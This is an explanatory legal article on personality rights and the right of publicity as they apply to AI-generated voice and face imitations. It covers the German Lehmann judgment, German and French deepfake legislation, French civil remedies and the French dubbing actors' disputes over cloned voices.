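# Civil-law personality rights and liability for generative AI

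## What is a personality right, and how does it differ from a right of publicity?

A German regional court, LG Berlin II (2025), ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to a voice actor who had never worked for him. The YouTuber had bought an AI-made imitation of the actor's voice and used it to narrate two videos that pointed viewers to his web shop.

The actor was Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, according to *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims 'Yippee-ki-yay'* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat. Copyright would not have helped him much, since it covers recordings and other works but not a person's voice. Lehmann relied instead on a personality right, a private right that protects attributes such as image, voice, name, honour and privacy. Every person holds this right and can enforce it in court without waiting for a prosecutor or regulator.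 Courts developed much of this law in disputes with newspapers and advertisers, and now apply it to generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request.

Personality rights belong mainly to civil-law countries, such as Germany, France, Brazil and Japan, whose legal systems rest on general codes. ("Civil law" can also mean all law that is not criminal law.) In common-law countries, such as the United States, England and India, the law rests largely on judicial precedent. English law protects reputation through the tort of defamation and private information through breach of confidence, but it has no single right covering the whole person.

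The closest American counterpart to a personality right is the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice. It exists chiefly in state law and began as a branch of privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to help Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had put on 25,000 posters, and the state legislature responded with a statute the next year (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining right of publicity*). Film stars and athletes wanted to be paid rather than left alone, and in 1953 a federal appeals court, ruling on baseball players' photographs, gave this commercial interest its own name.

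### How the two rights compare

Lehmann's fame raised his fee, but he could have sued without it. Everyone has personality rights, and an unknown person can sue over a fake if somebody could recognise them in it. In the United States, some states let anyone sue for a violation of the right of publicity, while others allow only people whose identity has commercial value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024).

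The sharper difference is that a right-of-publicity claimant usually has to show that the defendant used the identity commercially. Personality rights also protect against non-commercial uses, such as a fake nude that one pupil sends to another. The philosophical paper *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) criticises the right of publicity on this ground, arguing that a right with economic foundations cannot explain why people object to non-commercial abuse of their faces and voices.

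That criticism fits the core of the American right better than its edges. According to Post and Rothman, two American law professors, claimants use the right to protect dignity and autonomy as well as the value of a performance and of an identity. Many states also allow some claims over non-commercial uses. An American victim may have a separate privacy claim for "false light", but only if the depiction would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The United States therefore protects dignity, but piecemeal and unevenly. A bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right over digital replicas, meaning realistic AI-made imitations of an identifiable person's face, body or voice. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 June 2026, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

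The two traditions differ on whether the right can be sold. A German can license the use of a portrait or a voice but cannot transfer the non-material personality right itself, as Rösler (2012) explains in *Personality Rights*. American judges and scholars routinely describe the right of publicity as property that its holder may sell. Rothman (2012), in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*, points out that the owner of the right and the person whose face it concerns may then be different people, and that the owner could in theory stop that person from using their own identity. Courts have not always allowed such transfers. When the family of Ronald Goldman tried to collect a $33.5 million judgment by taking over O.J. Simpson's right of publicity, a California judge refused and compared the transfer to involuntary servitude.

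After a person dies, American heirs typically inherit the right of publicity as a commercial asset, while relatives in civil-law countries more often defend the dead person's memory. German and Chinese courts now allow for both. In Germany, the non-commercial part of a personality right ends at death, except for some protection based on human dignity, but heirs can assert the commercial part. Spain protects image and honour for 80 years after death, and Chinese relatives may sue to defend a dead person's name or likeness, according to DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026). In the United States, 27 states recognise some right after death, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the terms range from 20 years in Virginia to an indefinite period in Tennessee.

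Claimants under either right can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop or refrain from an act, usually backed by a fine or penalty payment. To repair the public record, civil-law courts may also order a correction, a reply in the same newspaper, publication of the judgment or, in China, an apology, depending on the country. Courts may also award money for non-material damage, which is harm such as distress or loss of dignity, and the claimant need not show a financial loss. French and Brazilian lawyers call this harm moral damage. The sums tend to be modest, and a French court may award only a symbolic amount.

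Lehmann asked instead for a hypothetical licence fee, which is what a person would have charged for a use that went ahead without their consent. His agent testified that fees for video advertising started at about €1,800 for limited use. The judges accepted €2,000 per video because the channel had 190,000 subscribers and the use had no time limit. An American claimant can often also demand the defendant's profits. German courts do not order that, though they may consider the profits when setting compensation for a serious violation.

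### One general right or several separate ones

Civil-law countries have built this protection in different ways. The drafters of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* protected a person's name but deliberately left out any general right of personality. Legislators added a right to one's image in 1907, and the criminal code protected honour. These separate protections looked inadequate after the 1949 constitution put human dignity first. Section 823 of the BGB provides compensation for injury to life, body, health, freedom, property "or another right", and in 1954 the Federal Court of Justice interpreted "another right" to include a general right of personality.

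The general right of personality is open-ended, so it covers attributes that no statute names, including voice. The Berlin judges noted that scholars disagree about whether protection of the voice comes from applying the image statute by analogy or directly from the general right. They did not resolve the question, because Lehmann's voice was protected either way.

French courts work without a general right of this kind. They began with the general fault clause of the Civil Code (Articles 1382 and 1383, now 1240 and 1241), which requires a person whose fault harms another to make good the harm. A Paris court used it to protect the image of the actress Rachel in 1858, long before any statute on the subject. Parliament added Article 9, on private life, in 1970, and the Press Act of 1881 has its own rules on honour. A French claimant therefore chooses among separate rights to image, privacy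 and honour, each with its own conditions, with the fault clause as a fallback.

The two designs often reach the same result, since a broad fault clause leaves judges nearly as much room as a broad right. They differ in what the claimant argues. A German claimant relies on an interest the law already protects, and the court asks whether the other side's interests outweigh it. A French claimant whose complaint fits none of the named rights has to show why the defendant's conduct was wrongful. This difference probably matters most for imitations that copy something no statute mentions, such as a manner of speaking.

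EU law has not harmonised personality rights, and the Rome II Regulation, which determines whose law governs many cross-border injuries, excludes violations of privacy and personality. A fake video that circulates in several member states may therefore raise separate questions under each country's law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does set common rules on the use of information about identifiable people. The Berlin judges decided their case on the personality right and found that applying the GDPR would not have changed the outcome.

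### Free expression, unlawfulness and fault

Courts always weigh a personality right against freedom of expression, so holding one does not guarantee winning a case. In Europe, the balance is grounded in the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10. Countries strike this balance differently. Rösler describes England as very lenient towards speech and France as much stricter, with some convergence under the influence of the European Court of Human Rights. For photographs of public figures in public places, German law falls in between.

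Lehmann's case shows how the weighing works. The YouTuber pleaded satire, and the judges accepted that the videos mocked the government, but not that they mocked Lehmann or Willis. The YouTuber had used the voice to attract viewers, and through them customers, so the commercial purpose prevailed. The judges also gave weight to the risk that viewers would think Lehmann endorsed a channel selling "woke zero" T-shirts, and to the YouTuber's failure to label the voice as AI-generated. The YouTuber could still criticise the government without using the voice.

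An interference that fails this test is unlawful, and unlawfulness is usually all that an injunction requires. Article 28 of the *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* is a clear example. It lets a person whose personality rights are unlawfully infringed seek protection against everyone who causes the infringement, and it treats an infringement as unlawful unless consent, an overriding interest or a statute justifies it. It does not require that the defendant knew or was careless. Article 28a lists orders to prohibit or end an infringement and leaves damages to separate provisions. German courts reach a similar result by applying, by analogy, section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets an owner stop interference with property.

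Damages usually require more than an injunction does. Section 823 of the German Civil Code requires an intentional or negligent act, and for non-material damage German courts also look for a serious injury or grave fault. The requirements differ because an injunction only stops the defendant from doing something they had no right to do, so good faith is no reason to let it continue. Damages make one person pay for another's loss, and the codes generally reserve that for people who meant the harm or could have avoided it with care.

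In Lehmann's case, the YouTuber had signed an undertaking to stop before the trial, so the judges did not need to order an injunction. They awarded Lehmann his lawyers' costs of €1,155.80 as damages under section 823, which required a finding of fault. They found that the YouTuber could have recognised that the use was unlawful. The €4,000 licence fee did not require fault because it was based on unjust enrichment, the principle that someone who gains at another's expense without a legal ground must hand back the value.

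Fault does not cleanly separate civil-law from common-law countries, since an English claimant can in principle win a defamation case without proving it. For digital replicas, though, American proposals take the opposite approach to the Swiss rule. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended that liability under a federal right require actual knowledge that the material was a replica of a particular person and that it was unauthorised. A company whose system generates millions of images would rarely know this about any one of them. Under a rule like the Swiss one, the company could still be ordered to stop if a court counted it among those causing the infringement.

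### Developer, deployer, platform, user

Those people are harder to identify with generative AI than with a newspaper. The developer trains a model or builds the AI system; the EU's AI Act uses the similar term "provider". A deployer uses the system or publishes its output, a platform carries material that other people post, and the user types the request. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a teenager making a fake at home is a user but not a deployer under the Act.

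In the Berlin case, the business that supplied the synthetic voice fell on the developer's side, the YouTuber was both deployer and user, and YouTube was the platform. If the web shop had instead let its customers type messages and hear them in the cloned voice, the shop would have been the deployer and each customer a user, while the supplier's role would have stayed the same.

The developer's side may include several companies. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of AI output into eight stages, from the creative works that end up as training data to the later adjustment of a finished system. One company may train a general model, another adapt it to a particular purpose, and a third put it online. The paper covers American copyright, but the same division of labour complicates a claim over a face or a voice, because the company that chose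 the recordings may not be the one that sold the result.

The central question in disputes over AI imitations is which of these actors is liable, and for what. Lehmann sued only the YouTuber, whose main defence was that he had paid for the voice. The judges rejected it because nobody had shown that Lehmann had agreed to let the supplier make the voice or pass it on. That reasoning could be used against the supplier, but the supplier was not a party and the judges did not rule on its liability. An order against the YouTuber covers two videos, while an order against the developer could keep the imitation from every other customer. To make the second order, a court would first have to hold that making or supplying a cloned voice, and not only publishing it, infringes the right of the person it copies.

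## How does German law protect a person's voice and face against AI imitation?

German law protects people against AI imitation through the constitution, the Civil Code and, for pictures, a statute from 1907. No statute mentions voice imitation, so judges have derived that protection from the general right of personality.

### From the constitution to a private claim

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 2(1) gives everyone the right to develop their personality freely. These articles bind the state, so a voice actor cannot sue a YouTuber under them alone. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for private disputes, applied them in private law in its 1954 ruling on section 823 of the Civil Code. The Federal Constitutional Court set out the wider principle in its 1958 Lüth ruling: basic rights affect disputes between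 private people indirectly, because judges must interpret private law in light of those rights.

Several of the cases that developed the general right involved fabrication. In the 1954 case, a newspaper had printed a lawyer's formal demand for a correction as a reader's letter, shortened so that it seemed to express the lawyer's personal opinion. In 1973 the Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview that a magazine had made up. Rösler describes such awards as contrary to the wording of the Civil Code, which did not provide money for this kind of non-material damage. In a 1994 case over another invented interview, with Caroline of Monaco, the Federal Court of Justice added that damages should also deter future offences. A synthetic video of a politician making a speech they never gave therefore raises a fairly old problem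 in German law.

A claimant must show more than an interference with the general right of personality. Property damage, such as a broken window, is normally unlawful in itself, but the general right of personality is a "framework right", whose limits a court sets only by weighing both sides' interests in the particular case. Judges consider whether the defendant intruded on the claimant's social, private or intimate sphere, and they give freedom of expression special weight. Untrue statements of fact generally get no protection, which weakens the defence of anyone who passes off a fake as a genuine recording. If the balance favours the claimant, they can seek an order under section 1004 or damages under section 823.

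### Faces

For pictures, the legislature did part of the balancing of interests in advance. Section 22 of the Art Copyright Act requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays their portrait. Section 23(1) makes exceptions, including for pictures from contemporary history and pictures that serve a higher interest of art. Section 23(2) withdraws these exceptions where publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown. A court dealing with a fake photograph of a minister would work through these steps in order, so a defendant without the minister's consent would first need an exception.

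The statute treats an image as a person's portrait if people can recognise the person in it, even if no camera ever recorded them. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice held that an advertisement restaging a scene from the film *The Blue Angel* with a lookalike was a portrait of its star, Marlene Dietrich. The same reasoning covers an AI-generated face that people recognise as a particular person.

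Section 22, however, covers the distribution and display of a picture but not its making. A man who generates a nude image of a colleague and keeps it on his phone does not violate Section 22. The general right of personality can fill this gap in a civil claim. Hoven, Friedrich and Schooltink (2026), in *Die aktuellen Vorschläge zum strafrechtlichen Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt*, argue that the right to one's own image and the right to sexual self-determination already protect people against the making of such a picture, because it turns them into a sexual object against their will whether or not anyone else sees it. They also think the maker's interest in producing the picture deserves little weight.

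### Voices

Section 22 has no equivalent for voices, so the courts applied the general right of personality directly. In the leading early case, a human impersonator had imitated a dead comedian's voice. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg held in 1989 that using a well-known voice in advertising intrudes on personality no less than using a picture or a name. LG Berlin II relied on that decision in 2025 and treated imitation by software like imitation by a person.

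A statute on voices would have given publishers clearer exceptions. Section 23 sets out which uses of a picture the law permits, but a publisher who uses a voice has to predict how a judge will weigh the interests, or hope that the judge applies section 23 by analogy. The Berlin judges tried both methods in Lehmann's case, and he won under each.

### After death, and for money

The 1989 claim concerned a dead man's voice, which raises the question of who can object after a person dies. In 1971 the Constitutional Court upheld a ban on *Mephisto*, Klaus Mann's novel about an actor who makes his career under the Nazis. Readers recognised the actor Gustaf Gründgens in it, and his adopted son obtained the ban after Gründgens died. The court held that Article 2 no longer applied, because the free development of personality requires a living person, but that the state's duty to protect human dignity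 under Article 1 continues after death. This protection covers only serious distortion or degradation, not every unwelcome use, and the need for it fades as memory of the person fades.

Marlene Dietrich's daughter sued the producer of a musical about her mother for using Dietrich's name and picture on merchandise. In 1999, the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial part of the personality right passes to the heirs. The court later limited this inherited part to ten years after death, the same period for which section 22 of the Art Copyright Act requires relatives' consent to publish a dead person's portrait.

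The Dietrich ruling also matters for living people. In it, the Federal Court said that a person's picture, name and other features, including the voice, can have considerable economic value, and that the person alone decides whether and on what terms others may use them commercially. Manfred Lehmann's claim for a fee relied on this passage. Without it, a voice actor would have had to ask for compensation for distress, which German courts award only for serious violations.

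### The Lehmann judgment

Lehmann's lawyer sent the YouTuber a warning letter in September 2023, and the court ruled on 20 August 2025. The YouTuber had three main defences. He said the voice was only an imitation, which he had picked because it sounded heroic and the software had suggested it. He also said that he had bought the right to use it and that the videos were satire.

The imitation defence failed because the judges asked whether the audience would think the voice was Lehmann's, not whether the sound came from him. They found that a not insignificant part of the audience would believe that the man who dubs Bruce Willis had spoken the commentary, and some viewers had named Lehmann in the comments. The IPKat compares this test to the one for trade marks, where courts ask whether customers would confuse two products. According to the judges, the YouTuber did wrong by causing this confusion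 with a deliberately similar voice, since viewers could think that Lehmann had agreed to its use.

The YouTuber disputed the link between the voice and Lehmann. His lawyer pointed out that Lehmann sounded different when he spoke in the courtroom. The judges answered that Lehmann had used his everyday voice there, not his dubbing voice, and that they still heard a clear resemblance. The YouTuber also argued that the public would connect the voice with Willis. The judges found this far-fetched, because everybody knows that Willis is not German and that German cinemas show dubbed versions of his films. Viewers did not need to know Lehmann's name for the voice to be linked to him.

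The judges contrasted the satire in Lehmann's case with a 2006 ruling on the car rental company Sixt. Sixt had published an advertisement with portraits of government ministers and had crossed out Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as finance minister. The company joked that it also leased cars to staff on probation. Lafontaine lost his claim for a fee because the advertisement commented on his own resignation, whereas the YouTuber's satire was not about Lehmann.

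The legal scholar Ellenberger argues that spreading a cloned voice without consent is always unlawful if it gives the impression that the person really made the statements, even when the work is art. The judges left this question open because the commercial use was already decisive.

### How the judges arrived at €4,000

Lehmann's main claim was for unjust enrichment under section 812 of the Civil Code. Because the use of a voice cannot be returned, section 818(2) requires payment of its value. The court sets this hypothetical licence fee at what reasonable parties would have agreed.

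The method goes back at least to 1956, when the actor Paul Dahlke won a fee after a photograph of him on a motor scooter appeared in an advertisement. Two years later, the Federal Court of Justice refused to calculate a fee for an amateur show jumper whose picture had appeared on posters for a sexual tonic, because a fee would imply that he would have agreed to this for money. It awarded him damages for non-material harm instead. The court has since dropped this objection. LG Berlin II, citing a 2021 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, explains that the claimant need not have been willing or even able to sell a licence. The payment compensates for the intrusion on a decision that belonged to the claimant, and the defendant showed by using the picture that it had value.

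This helps people who would not lend their face or voice to an advertiser at any price, but the reasoning depends on commercial use. The judges extended it from pictures to voices, and said that it makes no difference whether the defendant used AI or a human impersonator.

Lehmann's agent called him the most-booked advertising voice in Germany, and the judges found the agent's figures plausible. They put the fee at "at least" €2,000 per video, the amount Lehmann had asked for. A German civil court cannot award more than the claimant asks for, so the €4,000 total is weak evidence of what a famous cloned voice is worth.

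It also comes from a first-instance judgment, which was not yet final when heise online's *Personal rights* reported it. CMS's *Germany* (2024), a law firm's case tracker current to May 2026, lists Lehmann as the winner and mentions no appeal, but it mistakenly names a Munich court. Other courts may follow the Berlin court's reasoning but do not have to.

### Where the judgment stops

The defendant had made the videos but got the voice from a supplier. According to the judges, the interference was that he used the imitation as the soundtrack of his videos and then distributed them. They did not say how the supplier had produced the voice, whether it had trained its software on Lehmann's recordings, or whether selling such a voice is unlawful in itself. German courts have dealt with a different kind of claim against AI companies, over false statements by chatbots and search summaries.

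Lehmann would have a decent argument against the supplier. Under the Dietrich principle, he decides whether others may use his voice commercially, and a company that sells a copy of it is using it commercially. The supplier would probably answer that an imitation listed in a menu confuses nobody until a customer publishes something with it. A court that applies the confusion test strictly might accept that answer, but one that starts from the economic value of the voice might not.

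A label would probably not have made the YouTuber's use lawful in the Berlin case. The judges held the missing label against the YouTuber, but they did not say that adding one would have been enough.

The confusion they described was about consent, and a viewer who knows that a voice is synthetic may still assume that the actor licensed it. Even with a notice that Lehmann had not agreed, the YouTuber would still have profited from a well-known voice. A label should help more in satire and art, where Ellenberger's objection depends on listeners believing the words are real.

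Accidental resemblance is a harder problem. The judges spoke of a deliberately created similarity, and some deliberate imitation seems necessary, because people with naturally similar voices must be free to speak. Someone who publishes a software-generated voice may not know whom it resembles. The Berlin judges found that the YouTuber could have recognised the problem, but the licence fee did not depend on that finding. A business that innocently picks a synthetic voice from a list could therefore still owe a fee, at least if the supplier had deliberately copied a real person. If nobody had copied anyone, the claim would probably fail.

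The test also fits famous voices better than unknown ones, because a general audience cannot mistake an imitation for a voice it has never heard. Yet the general right of personality belongs to everyone, and Dittl and Arndt, in *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence*, read the ruling as protecting private individuals too. A court could ask whether friends or colleagues would recognise the speaker, as courts do with pictures. This would suit a cloned voice message sent to someone's family, where the harm is unrelated to advertising. Compensation is less certain. An unknown speaker would get a small licence fee for a commercial use, and for a private fake would have to show a violation serious enough for non-material damages.

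Dittl and Arndt also note that a dubbed voice might belong to the dubbing actor, the actor on screen or the character. In a different case, viewers might think of the hero of *Die Hard* before they thought of Lehmann. They add that German courts have been generous to artistic uses of celebrity pictures in advertising, as the Sixt case shows. If courts treat voices the same way, an advertiser who makes a joke about the speaker could use a clone of the speaker's voice without paying.

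### The deepfake bills

Victims who bring a civil claim must first find the culprit and pay a lawyer, and criminal law has so far offered little more help. Hoven and colleagues conclude that making a sexualised deepfake usually goes unpunished. Section 201a of the Criminal Code covers certain intimate or damaging "image recordings", and they argue that a face newly generated by software is not a recording of anyone. Defamation can apply when somebody passes the fake on, but perhaps not if viewers can easily see that it is fake. Section 33 of the Art Copyright Act punishes unlawful distribution of a portrait with up to one year in prison, but prosecutors rarely use it, and there are only 100 to 200 convictions a year.

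In July 2024 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, adopted a bill proposed by Bavaria (Teichmann, 2025). The bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum strafrechtlichen Schutz von Persönlichkeitsrechten vor Deepfakes* (2024), would have added a section 201b to the Criminal Code on violating personality rights through "digital forgery". The federal government began to address the subject seriously in spring 2026, after the actress Collien Fernandes accused her former husband of running fake profiles in her name. His lawyers dispute parts of her account.

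The Justice Ministry's draft contained two relevant offences. One covers making a sexualised deepfake or giving others access to it, and carries up to two years in prison. The other, a new version of section 201b, covers computer-made content that appears to show a real event and could seriously damage a person's reputation. If the person depicted is dead, this second offence covers showing or passing on the content, but not making it. The digital industry association BVDW (2026) welcomed that the second offence targets the harm done by deceptive content and does not criminalise the technology.

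Hoven and colleagues support the offence on sexualised deepfakes but doubt the value of section 201b. They argue that the new section adds little because anyone who passes off a damaging fake as real already commits defamation. It may also fail to cover cloned voices where people most need protection. The ministry wanted to include faked voice recordings, but the wording requires content about "another person". If somebody clones a woman's voice and sends obscene messages as though she had recorded them, the messages may not count as statements about another person. Hoven and colleagues therefore suggest extending the sexual offence to simulated voices.

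A clear label could take a fake outside Section 201b, which requires the appearance of a real event. For the separate offence covering sexualised deepfakes, the authors think a label should not be an excuse, because the picture degrades the person even if everyone knows it is fake. They want clearer wording on this point.

The cabinet approved a revised bill on 7 October 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Kabinett beschließt besseren Schutz vor digitaler Gewalt*, 2026). According to Köver's *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden* (2026), the bill would make it an offence to run a fake account in someone else's name if this could seriously damage the person's reputation. This would close part of the gap on impersonation, but it might not cover a single voice message sent without such an account. The bill would also give victims a civil claim against platforms to have unlawful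 content deleted.

In an opinion adopted on 20 November, the Bundesrat asked for a maximum sentence of five years, rather than two, for making or distributing intimate images without consent, whether real or fake (Köver, 2026, *Bundesrat will strengere Regeln für Smart Glasses*). It argued that a two-year maximum does not reflect how widely such images spread or how badly they violate personality rights. It also asked for changes to the offence on deceptive content. At that point, the bill still had to pass the Bundestag, the elected chamber.

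None of these proposals settles whether the company whose tool produced the fake is liable. The proposed offences apply to people who make, show or pass on particular content, and German criminal law punishes only individuals, not companies. The deletion claim applies to platforms. To get the cloned voice taken off the market, Lehmann would still have to rely on the general right of personality and section 1004.

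## What can a person copied by AI demand under French law?

A person copied by AI in France can ask a judge to order the imitation removed, claim compensation and file a criminal complaint. The civil claim takes more planning than in Germany, because France has no single general personality right.

### The civil rules

Article 9 of the Civil Code gives everyone a right to respect for their private life. It does not mention faces or voices, but courts have derived from it a right over one's own image. In 2021 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for private disputes, ruled that this right covers taking, keeping, reproducing and using a person's picture. The French right is therefore wider than the German statute on pictures. Software that "undresses" someone usually starts from a real photograph, so whoever makes the fake image arguably violates the image right before showing it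 to anybody. The Court of Cassation also holds that victims of an infringement are entitled to compensation without separately proving fault or harm.

Courts extended similar protection to voices decades ago. In a 1975 case over an advertisement that imitated the actor Claude Piéplu, a Paris court held that people can forbid an imitation of their voice if it could cause confusion or harm them in some other way. In a 1982 case over recordings of the soprano Maria Callas, a Paris court described the voice as a kind of sound image. The 1975 test goes further than the one the Berlin judges applied to Manfred Lehmann's voice, because it could cover a clone that misleads no one but causes other harm.

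The Paris Court of Appeal confirmed on 17 October 2025 that Article 9 protects the voice, according to DDG's *When Grand Corps Malade Makes a Voice Sing… Without Permission* (2025), a law firm's note on the case. A music journalist had complained in a web radio interview that handsome singers were disappearing. The performer Grand Corps Malade answered with the song "Des gens beaux" ("Beautiful People"), which included 33 seconds of the interview. The lower court had dismissed the journalist's claims on grounds of artistic freedom. The appeal judges disagreed, because the song could have criticised his remarks without using his voice. They awarded him €10,000 for moral damage.

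The defendants in the case argued that the general public could not identify the journalist, but the judges found it enough that people close to him, and listeners who knew of the controversy, could. Although the case involved a real recording, an unknown person whose cloned voice reaches only their family or colleagues could rely on the same reasoning.

Article 16 of the Civil Code prohibits violations of human dignity. It can be used against degrading fakes, including fakes of dead people, whom Article 9 does not protect because the right to privacy ends at death. In 2000 the Court of Cassation upheld a ruling against the publisher of *Paris Match* over a photograph of the murdered prefect Claude Érignac lying in the street, because the picture violated human dignity. Relatives can also object to the use of a dead person's image if it attacks that person's memory in a way that harms the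 relatives personally. French case law is less settled than German law on whether heirs inherit the commercial value of a face or voice.

A claimant who falls back on the general fault clause, Article 1240, must prove a fault, a loss and a causal link between the two. Since 2000 the Court of Cassation has refused to let claimants use this clause against abuses of free expression that the Press Act of 1881 already covers. A fake video of a mayor confessing to bribery may count as defamation under the Press Act, in which case the mayor would normally have only three months from publication to sue.

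### Urgent applications

The journalist's appeal judgment came more than four years after the interview. A person who urgently needs a fake taken down can use the *référé*, an application for a provisional order. Dahan's *Why deepfakes pose a threat to women’s IP rights* lists it first among the remedies for victims.

The claimant usually starts by asking a court officer to record the offending page, then summons the defendant to a hearing. In very urgent cases, a judge can authorise a summons at a few days' notice. On 12 September 2025, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025), the city's main first-instance court, allowed an association to summon a publisher over a forthcoming book. It heard the case on 17 September and issued its order the next day.

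At the hearing, the claimant can rely on Article 9, which allows urgent measures against intrusions into the intimate side of private life. When the press infringes privacy or image rights, the Court of Cassation treats the infringement itself as proof of urgency. The claimant can also rely on Article 835 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires either imminent harm or a "manifestly unlawful disturbance". The judge can act under Article 835 even if the defendant raises a serious defence, but a disturbance must still be manifestly unlawful. A cloned voice in an investment scam should easily meet that test, while a satirical song probably would not, given that two courts disagreed about Grand Corps Malade's song.

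The judge can order the defendant to remove the material and not to publish it again, and can award an advance on damages if the defendant has no serious ground to dispute the debt. The order takes effect at once, but it does not bind the court that later tries the full case. Claimants can also ask for the ruling to be publicized. In a copyright dispute before the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2024), the claimants asked for a notice of the ruling to fill at least a third of the home page of the news site Blast.

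Under platform law, a court can also order anyone who can help prevent or stop harm from online content to do so, even if they are not at fault, but the order must be proportionate. In December 2025 the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) refused to block the whole Shein site over sexual products sold there, because the company had reacted quickly and introduced controls. The court instead prohibited Shein from selling pornographic products again without proper age checks. A judge asked to shut down an entire voice generator because of one cloned voice would probably look for a similarly narrow order.

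### How a daily penalty works

French judges can back an order with an *astreinte*, a sum that the defendant owes for each day of delay. In the Grand Corps Malade case, the appeal judges gave the two music companies four months to remove the journalist's voice from future uses of the song and video. After that, the companies would owe €500 for each day of delay.

If the defendant disobeys, the claimant must return to court, where a judge sets the final penalty based on the defendant's conduct and any difficulties in complying. At €500 a day, a 60-day delay would produce a penalty of at most €30,000, which the judge could reduce. The judge can cancel the penalty if an outside cause prevented compliance. The claimant receives the money on top of any damages.

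An AI developer would probably raise technical difficulties at this second stage. A company can delete a named voice from a catalogue in minutes, but it is harder to prevent a general image model from ever drawing a particular face. A developer that tried several filters should therefore owe less than one that ignored the order. The claimant could reply that the company chose to keep selling a system it could not control.

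### Dubbing actors and cloned voices

So far, many recent French disputes about cloned voices have ended without a judgment on whether cloning is lawful. Françoise Cadol has been the French voice of Lara Croft, heroine of the *Tomb Raider* video games, since 1996. In summer 2025, a re-release of three of the games included new lines in an AI clone of her voice. Cadol sent the publisher a formal demand to stop, and it removed the material.

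Mouron (2026) points out in *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle* that people can control the use of their voice only if listeners connect it to them, but French players connect Cadol's voice with a fictional character. The Berlin judges overcame a similar objection in Lehmann's case. The Paris Court of Appeal's approach to recognition should also help Cadol, since her colleagues and many fans know the voice is hers.

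On 30 January 2026 eight dubbing actors, the French voices of stars such as Harrison Ford, Julia Roberts and Angelina Jolie, sent formal demands to two American companies, VoiceDub and Fish Audio. They alleged that the companies sold clones of their voices in paid text-to-speech catalogues. The actors demanded €20,000 each and gave the companies eight days to remove the clones, according to Particle.news' *Eight French Dubbing Actors Serve U.S. AI Firms Over Alleged Voice Cloning*. VoiceDub took down everything the letters listed, but about a dozen voice models stayed on Fish Audio for a time, according to Particle.news' *VoiceDub Pulls Alleged French Voice Clones After Legal Threats*.

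By April the group had grown to 25 actors, and the two companies had removed 47 voice models, according to the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026). The actors were still seeking damages. The removals encouraged Spanish voice actors, and in November their campaign group Pasave was considering legal action, according to del Amo's *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA* (2026). But the French actors won the removals through formal demands, so the result sets no precedent.

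Denis Podalydès, an actor at the Comédie-Française, went to court over a YouTube channel, "Les Voix Philosophiques", that had used a clone of his voice to read philosophy lessons. The most popular lesson drew more than 317,000 plays. The channel closed in February 2026. Its owner was anonymous, so on 21 April Podalydès summoned Google, YouTube's parent company, to obtain their identity, according to Puremédias' *On ne peut pas voler l'image ou la voix d'un comédien* (2026). The performers' rights society Adami joined the case, hoping for a landmark ruling that nobody may steal a performer's image or voice.

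The Paris court ordered Google to identify the channel's creator, according to the OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026). Krug's *Denis Podalydès : l'acteur obtient une première victoire judiciaire* (2026) calls this a first court victory, but the court has not yet decided whether the channel broke the law.

The case may not produce a ruling on Article 9 either. A summary by the law firm Delsol Avocats on Mondaq's *France* page presents it as a case about performers' neighbouring rights, which cover recorded performances and exist alongside copyright. Podalydès and Adami had gathered evidence that the channel's owner used samples of the actor's recordings. Neighbouring rights suit an actor who has recorded many audiobooks, but they are little use to most people. The journalist in the Grand Corps Malade case lost on this point because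 a radio interview is not an artistic performance.

No French court appears to have held an AI developer liable under Article 9. The actors' claim against VoiceDub and Fish Audio would be a good test. A company that offers a recognisable actor's voice to paying customers is itself exploiting that voice, and under the 1975 ruling the actor could cite lost work as well as confusion. The companies might reply that users created the clones and the companies only host them. A French court would have to establish its jurisdiction over the American defendants before considering that argument.

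### The deepfake offences

Article 226-8 of the Penal Code originally punished people who published a montage of somebody's words or image without consent. A law of 21 May 2024 extended it to pictures and sound generated by an algorithm. The article prohibits showing such content to the public or a third party without the consent of the person it depicts. According to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*, it does not apply if the content is obviously artificial or the publisher expressly says it is. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, rising to two years and €45,000 for online publication, according to Desmarais's *Denmark fights back against deepfakes with copyright protection*.

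Podalydès filed a criminal complaint for this offence against the unknown owner of the channel. Article 226-8 refers to a person's image or "words" (*paroles*) but does not mention the voice, so a defendant could argue that a clone reading out a philosophy text copies the actor's voice without attributing any words to him. A court may well reject this reading as too narrow, since listeners would believe that Podalydès had spoken.

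Article 226-8-1 makes sexual deepfakes a separate offence, even when they are labelled as AI-generated. The penalty is up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or up to three years and €75,000 if the deepfake is published online. The Centre Hubertine Auclert, which works on gender equality, warns that professionals who support victims still know little about the legal remedies.

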